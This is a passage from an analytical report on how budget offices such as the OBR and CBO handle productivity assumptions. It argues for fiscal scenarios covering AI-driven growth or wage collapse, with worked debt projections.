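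By the autumn, forecasters expected another cut to projected productivity growth, which would make it harder for the government to meet its main fiscal rule, that tax revenue must cover day-to-day spending by 2029-30. The Resolution Foundation estimated that lowering productivity growth by 0.2 points a year would open a £14 billion gap. *Navigating in the fog*, by the think tank IPPR, implies a gap of about £17 billion for the same change. IPPR used only the OBR's pessimistic scenario, while the Resolution Foundation averaged the optimistic and pessimistic ones.

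Treasury officials resented the timing and pressed the OBR to give the government credit for its growth policies, according to Stewart's *Treasury pressing OBR over growth plan amid tension over downgrade* (2025). In August, a member of Parliament had asked what the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had discussed with the OBR about its decision to call AI's effect on productivity uncertain (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Two economists quoted in City AM's *OBR risks being ‘unreasonably pessimistic’ as Reeves set to be given leeway* objected to assuming that productivity would stay almost stagnant, partly because AI might be the next general-purpose technology.

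IPPR wanted the OBR to wait before changing its productivity forecast, because the Bank of England had just raised its forecast to within about 0.1 percentage points of the OBR's, and the OBR had not yet assessed planning reform or the new industrial strategy. The data were also unreliable. Before the pandemic, statisticians typically revised a year's productivity growth by about 0.6 percentage points within three years.

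The Resolution Foundation doubted the official productivity data but still favoured cutting the OBR's productivity growth assumption. Official figures showed output per hour falling by 0.5 percent in the year to mid-2025, while the foundation's own estimate, which used tax records to count workers, showed a rise of 1.6 percent. The foundation gave more weight to 17 years of weak growth than to one good year. It also criticised the OBR for leaving the assumption largely unchanged for eight years and for not explaining what would lead to a revision.

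In November the OBR cut its assumption for trend productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points. It expected the rate to rise from 0.7 percent in 2026 to 1.0 percent in 2030, according to Moore in *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*. Reeves replied that the government had beaten that year's growth forecast and said "we will beat them again", the BBC reported.

The OBR's decision shows that an independent forecaster can resist a government that wants a more favourable forecast. Its reasoning was sound for ordinary growth but would make it slow to recognise an AI boom. If one strong year counts for little against 17 weak ones, and the data may be wrong by 0.6 points, an AI effect of a few tenths of a point would be hard to detect for years. If AI added 0.6 points a year more to productivity growth than the OBR expected, and the OBR again waited eight years before a major revision,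 output per hour would by then be about 5 percent above its forecast.

### Cautious, or only backward-looking?

Official growth assumptions, often called conservative, are close to past experience but not necessarily low. The OBR's assumptions were close to past experience and too optimistic for over a decade. The US Trustees assume faster productivity growth than CBO does, which makes their projection the less cautious of the two.

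A forecast based on average past growth will be too high when growth slows and too low when it speeds up. Excluding the effects of new laws, CBO's revenue forecasts from 1996 to 1999 were more than 5 percent too low for the following year, mainly because CBO had not foreseen the boom. Its forecasts in 1981, 1990 and 1991, when the economy was in recession, were too high by at least as much.

CBO's January 2001 projections are usually cited as a warning against trusting a technology boom. CBO expected federal surpluses totaling $5.6 trillion over the next ten years, enough to pay off all redeemable debt by 2006. It assumed that most of the recent acceleration in productivity would last, and it published two alternative projections.

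| | Productivity growth, % a year | Total surplus, 2002–2011, $ trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic scenario | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Baseline | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| Optimistic scenario | 3.2 | 8.9 |

The government instead ran a total deficit of $6.2 trillion. CBO (2011) attributes $8.5 trillion of the $11.8 trillion swing to new laws and $3.3 trillion to economic and technical changes. Without the new laws, the surplus would have been about $2.3 trillion, which is above CBO's pessimistic scenario. (CBO calls this breakdown very rough, because it uses the original estimate of what each law would cost.)

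Over half of the $3.3 trillion arose between 2009 and 2011, after the financial crisis. Much of the earlier shortfall came from tax revenue. In *Baseline Budget Projections*, Labonte (2008) attributes about a third of the deterioration by January 2005 to technical revisions, such as those for weaker tax revenue than CBO had predicted. Productivity growth did not slow until around the middle of the decade. Projecting the computing boom forward was therefore a smaller error than the story of the vanished surplus suggests.

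The surplus projections did more damage through the decisions they encouraged. Frankel argues that the White House's own forecast of nearly $5 trillion in surpluses helped it persuade Congress to approve tax cuts and extra spending. Reischauer (2002), a former CBO director, put the ten-year cost of the June 2001 tax cut at $1.7 trillion, including interest. He advised legislators to use such projections with "utmost caution". If CBO's baseline assumed an AI boom, Congress might well cut taxes or raise spending before the extra revenue arrived.

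### The case for staying close to the past

The best argument for current practice is that past growth has been steady. US income per person has grown by about 1.9 percent a year since 1870, through electrification, cars, antibiotics and computers. Each of these technologies seems to have kept growth going as the gains from earlier ones faded, and AI may do the same. An agency that had raised its growth projection for each of these past technologies would usually have been too optimistic.

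This argument depends on AI being like earlier technologies, which made people more productive but still required human labour. The 150 years of data also begin in 1870, when the United States was already industrialising, so they contain no change as large as the Industrial Revolution, the benchmark that defines transformative AI.

Defenders of these assumptions can also argue that overestimating growth does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a government has debt equal to 100 percent of GDP, pays a real interest rate of 2 percent, expects real growth of 2 percent and balances its budget before interest. If growth turns out to be 1 percent, debt reaches 134 percent of GDP after 30 years. If growth is 3 percent, debt falls to 75 percent. The two changes in debt are similar in size, so the argument depends on their consequences. High debt can alarm lenders, and a government can hand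 out unexpected revenue more easily than it can cut a promised pension. People close to retirement have little time to make up for a cut.

Caution can also do harm. If a government raises taxes now to fill a gap that growth would have filled, today's workers pay for the benefit of people who will be much richer. IPPR similarly warned that a premature downgrade now would force damaging tax rises or spending cuts. Frankel's evidence of political optimism probably still justifies a cautious baseline, but it justifies leaving out a fast-growth scenario only if politicians would treat that scenario as a promise. The experience of 2001 makes that a reasonable fear.

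Another defence is that nobody can calculate the probability of an AI boom. No data exist for an economy in which AI does most of the work, and surveys of experts are a poor substitute because their answers vary widely. This is a strong objection to including transformative AI in a baseline or a probability range, but a weak one to including it in a scenario, which needs no probability. In 2001 CBO published two alternative scenarios while stating that "no exact probability calculations" were possible for them.

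### The case against it

Critics can reply that past growth is weak evidence about an economy in which AI does most research and most other work, because a limited supply of human workers and researchers held back growth in every year the averages cover.

This argument affects the baseline only if AI reaches that level within the projection period and then raises growth a great deal. Answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, which gives some support to the timing. Economists are much more doubtful about the effect on growth because of bottlenecks, but the median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey still expected growth of 3.5 percent in the late 2040s if AI progresses rapidly. Someone can therefore fully accept the bottleneck objection and still find the official ranges too narrow.

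A narrow range of scenarios can also mislead by holding constant the variable that ends up mattering most. In July 2020, the OBR published three scenarios for the pandemic, with fast, medium and slow recoveries. GDP stayed within their range over the next five years. But all three used the same path for inflation, with prices rising about 8 percent over the period. Prices actually rose 24 percent. By 2024-25, public spending was £216 billion higher than in the central scenario and revenue was £180 billion higher. Borrowing was fairly close to that scenario mainly because the two errors offset each other.

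Official productivity tests have a similar weakness, because they vary growth while holding labour's share of income constant or close to it. CBO's 2001 scenarios did better by covering productivity growth from 1.5 to 3.2 percent, a range nearly three times as wide as the US Trustees' today, and by varying health spending and the share of income paid in tax. CBO judged that even these scenarios were well within the uncertainty implied by its own forecasting record.

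A low growth assumption is prudent only if AI affects the budget mainly by making people richer and easier to tax. But in the Washington Examiner author's model, raising productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.7 percent increases the 2035 deficit from 7.2 to 7.9 percent of GDP. With faster growth, the real interest rate on government debt is half a point higher, and health care becomes more expensive relative to everything else because its own productivity doesn't improve.

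Most other researchers find that faster growth reduces debt, and this model's contrary result depends heavily on health care gaining almost nothing from AI. The argument about prudence requires only that some plausible kinds of AI progress would leave the public finances worse off than in the baseline. The OBR's halved wage share and the longer lives in Harris and colleagues' projections are both examples, and neither requires explosive growth.

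## How scenario practice could be revised

A budget office could study an AI boom, or a collapse in wages, without changing its baseline. The easiest way is to rerun the projection with a wider range of productivity growth. Governments would probably learn more from a small set of scenarios in which growth, wages, employment and interest rates change together, but these would take more work. In the worked example below, two such scenarios leave US debt at 198 percent of GDP, although the government collects more than twice as much tax in one as in the other.

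As of late 2026, no official fiscal body appears to have committed to publishing a scenario with transformative AI. The UK government has written five general AI scenarios for its departments, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has run its own exercise.

### Korinek's case for scenario planning

Korinek (2023) argues in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* that governments should plan for several possible AI outcomes rather than one, just as an investor who cannot tell which shares will rise buys several.

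He relates the disagreement about AI to the open question of whether the brain limits how complex a task people can master. If there is no limit, workers can keep moving to harder work as machines take over the easier work, as they have since the Industrial Revolution. If there is a limit, AI may reach it, and workers would then have no harder work to move to.

Korinek proposes three scenarios: business as usual, AGI within 20 years and AGI within five. In 2023 he gave each a probability above 10 percent. He did so again in the slides for JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), where the fastest timeline became three to five years. These estimates are loose, since any one of the scenarios could have a probability of nearly 80 percent, but they are enough for his argument because a one-in-ten chance that wages collapse would justify some preparation.

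Korinek wants governments to test taxes, safety nets and financial rules against each scenario and to have teams of experts update the probabilities regularly. As one preparation, he suggests a small basic income that a government could raise quickly if necessary. In *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future*, he also urged US senators to plan this way.

### Wider ranges and separate scenarios

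Widening the productivity range is the easiest reform, because the office changes one input and reruns the same model, but it could still be informative. Debt keeps rising even in the OBR's fastest case, where output per hour grows by 1.8 percent a year. David Miles, a member of the committee that runs the OBR, told peers in July 2026 that growth of about 2.2 percent would roughly stabilise the debt ratio if governments did not spend all the proceeds, according to the transcript in the Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *OBR* (2026). With an upper case only 0.4 points faster, Parliament would therefore have seen roughly where debt stops rising.

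Miles also conceded that the OBR's upside case might prove too pessimistic. The main objection to simply raising it is that wages, jobs and interest rates would stay on their usual paths, so faster growth would nearly always look like good news.

A separate AI scenario can change those too without changing the baseline, so the estimated cost of every new law stays the same. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility already treats climate change this way. In its July 2025 report, it started from paths for global emissions and temperature, estimated the economic damage and then worked out the cost to the public finances. It also estimated the cost of cutting emissions, using a path from the Climate Change Committee, the government's statutory adviser. An office that knows little about AI could likewise take its technological assumptions from specialists.

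The results of the climate work also resemble the AI problem, because in both cases a new technology shrinks something the government taxes heavily. Tom Josephs, Miles's colleague, told the Lords Economic Affairs Committee that the move to net zero would cost the government around 20 percent of GDP over 50 years, mostly in lost revenue from fuel duty and similar taxes. The OBR has also modelled sudden shocks, and in 2022 it modelled a cyber-attack on critical infrastructure.

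A separate scenario takes perhaps a chapter's work every few years, but readers can easily ignore it. The OBR has a scenario in which a major shock hits the economy about once a decade, as has happened recently. Josephs called it "a more plausible central scenario than the one that we call the baseline", but the OBR still puts its smooth-growth baseline first.

### The UK's AI Scenarios 2030

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) could supply the technological assumptions. The office, which advises ministers on science, published the scenarios in June as a "shared baseline" for thinking about AI across government.

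| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Economy | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | minimal gain | losses confined to certain sectors and roles |
| Open Frontier | as in Slow Burn | modest gain | considerable losses |
| Augmented Growth | matches most people at most cognitive tasks | boom | unemployment stable |
| Transformation Economy | as in Augmented Growth | weak demand cancels most of the gain | unemployment as high as in a recession |
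| Take-Off | outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | substantial growth | widespread losses |

A budget office could copy the Government Office for Science's method for building AI scenarios as well as their content. For the first edition, in 2023, the Office chose five major uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. It discarded those that made no sense, and experts picked five of the remaining 13. The new edition treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty, separate from how widely people use AI.

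The scenarios also suit a fiscal projection because they assume that the UK government does not respond, just as the OBR's projections hold policy fixed. In Transformation Economy, only half of displaced workers find new jobs, profits flow abroad, revenue from taxing wages falls and welfare spending rises. This is close to the OBR's calculation of a halved wage share, but it includes the unemployment and lost profits that the OBR left out.

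The scenarios contain few numbers. They give no paths for wages, interest rates or tax revenue, and they cover the years after 2030 only in short outlooks to 2040. But in one outlook, the economy could expand by as much as a third over the 2030s under Augmented Growth. That is about 2.9 percent a year, roughly twice the growth in the OBR's baseline.

No fiscal body appears to have used AI Scenarios 2030 yet. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) published its wage-share calculation three weeks after the scenarios came out, and its notes cite academic papers and think tanks. That was probably too soon for the OBR to use them, so its next long-term report will be a better test. The Government Office for Science says a new AI Economics Institute will analyse the effects of automation on growth in more detail, which might fill in some of the missing figures.

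### Scenarios in which several things change at once

A joint scenario sets growth, labour's share of income, employment, interest rates and longevity together. Bank stress tests already work this way, and supervisors do not assign the scenario a probability. Fiscal forecasters have also used the technique: in 2017 the OBR estimated how a Bank of England stress scenario would affect the public finances.

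The extra work in a combined scenario is deciding how each variable should respond to the others. This seems manageable, since Harris and two colleagues built a ten-year scenario that combines faster growth with lower death rates, job losses and higher interest rates. CBO's newest sensitivity analysis instead estimates the effect of each of its four scenarios separately.

The main objection to joint scenarios is that readers cannot tell which assumption drives the result. An office can deal with this by adding the changed assumptions one at a time and publishing the effect of each.

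### Three AI scenarios for a budget office

Suppose a US budget office wanted three AI scenarios for the next thirty years. It could take most of the numbers from published work.

| | Shared gains | Job losses | Rapid growth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, % a year | 2.5 | 2.1 | 5 | Dynan and colleagues; the same with fewer workers; Forecasting Research Institute panel |
| Labour share after 30 years, % | 60 | 45 | 45 | Korinek and colleagues' extreme case |
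| Adults in the labour force, % | 62 | 55 | 55 | economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues |
| Real interest rate, % | 2.5 | 2.1 | 5 | the rule linking growth and interest rates |
| Yearly fall in death rates, % | 0.74 | 0.74 | 2 | *The Fiscal Frontier* |
| Policy question | Does growth alone reduce debt? | Does the tax base survive a fall in labour income? | Can the government keep enough of the gains? | |

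In the job-loss scenario, output per worker grows as fast as in the first scenario, but 11 percent fewer people work, so GDP ends only 3 percent above the baseline. This attributes the whole fall in the labour force to AI, although ageing would cause some of it.

The baseline is the simplified one from the earlier debt example, with growth and interest both at 2 percent. The tax rate on capital is again 10 percentage points lower than the rate on labour. The first results leave out support for displaced workers and the cost of longer lives.

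| After 30 years | Baseline | Shared gains | Job losses | Rapid growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP (baseline = 100) | 100 | 116 | 103 | 239 |
| Revenue, % of GDP | 18 | 18 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Real revenue (baseline = 100) | 100 | 116 | 94 | 219 |
| Debt if spending keeps pace with GDP, % of GDP | 175 | 175 | 198 | 198 |
| Debt if a quarter of spending stays at its baseline amount, % of GDP | 175 | 164 | 196 | 146 |

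Growth alone does not reduce debt if interest rates rise as much as growth and the government lets spending keep pace with GDP. Restraining a quarter of spending lowers debt by 11 points in the shared-gains scenario and by 52 in the rapid one. A budget office should therefore state its spending rule as prominently as its growth rate.

How AI affects the tax base depends on growth. In the job-loss scenario, the country is slightly richer than in the baseline, but the government collects 6 percent less tax. OpenAI has also warned, in a paper quoted by Axios, that AI could erode the taxes that pay for Social Security and Medicaid, the health scheme for people on low incomes. In the rapid scenario, labour's share falls just as far, yet revenue more than doubles. Debt is 198 percent of GDP in both scenarios, so an office that published only the debt ratio would hide the difference in revenue.

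Supporting people who lose their jobs could cost more than the lost tax revenue. A seven-point fall in the labour force is about 19 million people. The larger of the two payments in the Yale analysis is $42,400 per person, so support at that level would cost around $800 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of today's GDP. If that cost built up evenly over thirty years, debt in the job-loss scenario would reach almost 240 percent of GDP.

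Longer lives affect debt less. If their cost levelled off after twenty years at the 0.9 percent of GDP estimated in *The Fiscal Frontier*, they would add about 16 percentage points to the ratio of debt to GDP in the rapid-growth scenario. The office could test how much of that increase a later retirement age would offset.

### Probabilities from expert surveys

None of these scenarios has a probability attached, so a finance minister may reasonably ask how seriously to take them. A budget office could ask economists, AI specialists and experienced forecasters how likely each scenario is, and publish their answers. The survey of economic growth experts used in estimating the US social cost of carbon is a precedent.

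Good surveys are expensive, and even Karger and colleagues had a small sample. Many researchers also doubt that the answers would be informative. Dynan and colleagues declined to assign probabilities to their scenarios because doing so seemed "exceedingly difficult", and the Government Office for Science also left probabilities out.

The office could publish the probabilities given by economists and AI specialists separately, because a single pooled figure would give a false impression of agreement. It should also avoid averaging results across scenarios. If the job-loss scenario had a probability of 10 percent, it would raise expected debt by only about 2 percent of GDP, which looks negligible. The probability is more useful for deciding how much to spend on preparing for that outcome.

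### Models that include automation

In most official models, analysts have to enter an AI boom by hand as faster growth in total factor productivity. Models that explicitly include automation start from the share of tasks that AI can do and use it to calculate output and wages.

In Epoch AI's GATE model, companies invest part of the economy's output in computing. More computing and better algorithms let AI perform more tasks, and this automation raises output, which pays for further investment. Users can adjust the assumptions and see how the whole projection changes.

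Korinek and Suh's model ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that AI automates the simplest ones first. JVI's slides describe the result as a race between automation and capital accumulation. New capital makes the remaining human work more valuable, while automation leaves less of it. In Korinek's summary, wages rise at first in all three of his scenarios, then plummet in the two with AGI as AI approaches the ability to do everything.

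That pattern would be dangerous for a government that depends on taxing wages, because revenue could look healthy until shortly before it collapsed. The worked example above would not capture this pattern, because in it labour's share falls evenly for thirty years.

These models are better suited to designing scenarios than to producing a baseline. They do not contain a tax code or a pension scheme, so a budget office would have to connect them to its own model, which could take years. Their results also depend on quantities that nobody has measured well, such as how easily one task can replace another. Epoch AI itself considered the timing of GATE's acceleration implausible. As a smaller first step, the OBR could let the exponent on hours worked, which it fixes at 0.67, fall as AI takes over tasks, and labour's share of income would fall with it.

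### Signs that would trigger a revision

Agreeing in advance on what would change the projection is the most politically demanding option, because it limits an office's freedom to wait. Korinek suggests monitoring AI's performance on work tasks, investment in AI, its use across industries, and finally productivity and employment.

The US Trustees could use their own projection to decide when to publish a scenario in which labour's share of GDP keeps falling. They expect the share to recover from 58.0 percent in 2025 to 61.2 percent in 2035, which would put it at about 59 percent in 2028 if the recovery were steady. They could promise to publish the scenario if the share is below 58 percent by then.

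Miles thinks the first sign that AI is changing the economy may be companies cutting recruitment sharply even though they are optimistic about demand. He told the Lords Economic Affairs Committee that he saw no obvious evidence of this yet. Baroness Penn, who had asked him what to look for, pointed out that the change might be so fast that little time would pass between the first signs and large effects.

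A US Senate bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would make companies report layoffs caused by AI, but it had stalled in committee by July 2026. Elmendorf told The Center Square, in an interview carried by Columbia Gorge News, that attempts to establish why people lost their jobs generally fail. A trigger based on total employment would avoid that problem, though an ordinary recession could set it off.

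Official data are also late and subject to large revisions. A false alarm would do little harm if the trigger only required the office to publish a new scenario, but an automatic change to the baseline would be much riskier.

### How scenarios can mislead

Readers may mistake a scenario for a forecast. Dynan and colleagues found that debt would be 49 percentage points of GDP lower in their most disruptive scenario, but Elmendorf told The Center Square that this holds only if the government does nothing about the disruption, which he neither expects nor recommends. A headline that gave only the debt figure would omit this condition.

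Politicians may also spend the proceeds of growth before they arrive. Third Way's *Democrats have options to meet fiscal goals*, a memo from a centre-left US think tank, counts the Yale estimate that AI could reduce the deficit by a net 0.8 percent of GDP by 2035 as 15 percent of the gap to a deficit target of 3 percent. The Yale estimate came from one modelled boom. If a government raised spending by 1 percent of GDP in expectation of a boom that never came, debt in the simplified baseline would reach 205 percent of GDP after thirty years instead of 175 percent.

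The timing makes this more tempting. *Before AI gains materialize* (Bove, 2026) reports a warning from the rating agency Moody's that the gains from AI may be years away while governments face the costs now. Budget offices could reduce the risk by refusing to count revenue projected in a scenario towards fiscal targets or the cost of new laws, and by always showing a disappointing AI scenario next to a favourable one.

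Exact figures can also make a projection look more certain than it is. In the worked example, the debt figure of 198 percent of GDP depends on a 10-point gap between the tax rates on labour and capital. Debt would be 187 percent with a 5-point gap and 210 percent with a 15-point gap. An office should publish that range or round the figure to "about 200 percent".

### Who could require the change

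British ministers say it is up to the OBR whether to publish an AI scenario. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked the chancellor to request a scenario in which AI speeds up productivity. Reynolds replied for the Treasury that the OBR has discretion over what it publishes (Reynolds 2025, *Economic Situation*). When asked whether the Treasury's own long-term modelling included AI, Reynolds again referred to the OBR's work (Reynolds 2025, *Fiscal Policy*). A September question about commissioning the OBR to assess AI's fiscal effects got a similar answer, according to Parallel Parliament.

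The OBR can act without an instruction, as it did when it published a faster-productivity scenario and, a year later, its wage-share calculation. It normally alternates between long-term projections and detailed studies of particular risks. Josephs told the Lords Economic Affairs Committee that the 2027 study might cover education spending or adaptation to climate change. He did not list AI, but said the OBR was open to ideas. If the OBR chose AI, the Treasury would have to respond formally to the report.

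The next external review of the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) could ask for a joint AI scenario. The OBR devoted its whole 2026 report to long-term sustainability partly because an external review in 2025 had recommended a broader assessment. That review also prompted the list of research priorities that accompanies the OBR's *Advisory panel*. A joint AI scenario would have effects beyond the OBR, because organisations inside and outside government use the OBR's published long-term economic assumptions in their own models.

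In the United States, members of Congress can ask CBO for specific scenarios. CBO produced a thirty-year debt projection with higher interest rates in response to a letter from Senator Merkley, and members could request another with 5 percent growth and a falling labour share. Elmendorf told The Center Square in July that Congress was "definitely behind" on AI's fiscal effects. For Social Security, the next technical panel could recommend an AI scenario, but the Trustees could decline, as they did with the 2019 panel's advice to assume slower productivity growth.

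The IMF could spread the practice more widely because it regularly reviews its members' economies and public debt. In December 2025 it brought economists and AI experts together for its *Workshop on Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Korinek's research initiative helped organise. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the workshop's scenario exercise. Barhoumi and colleagues state that the views are their own, so the paper does not commit the IMF to anything, but the IMF's page on artificial intelligence lists bringing AI into its economic surveillance as current work. A standard AI scenario in the IMF's reviews would reach finance ministries that have no independent budget office to write one.
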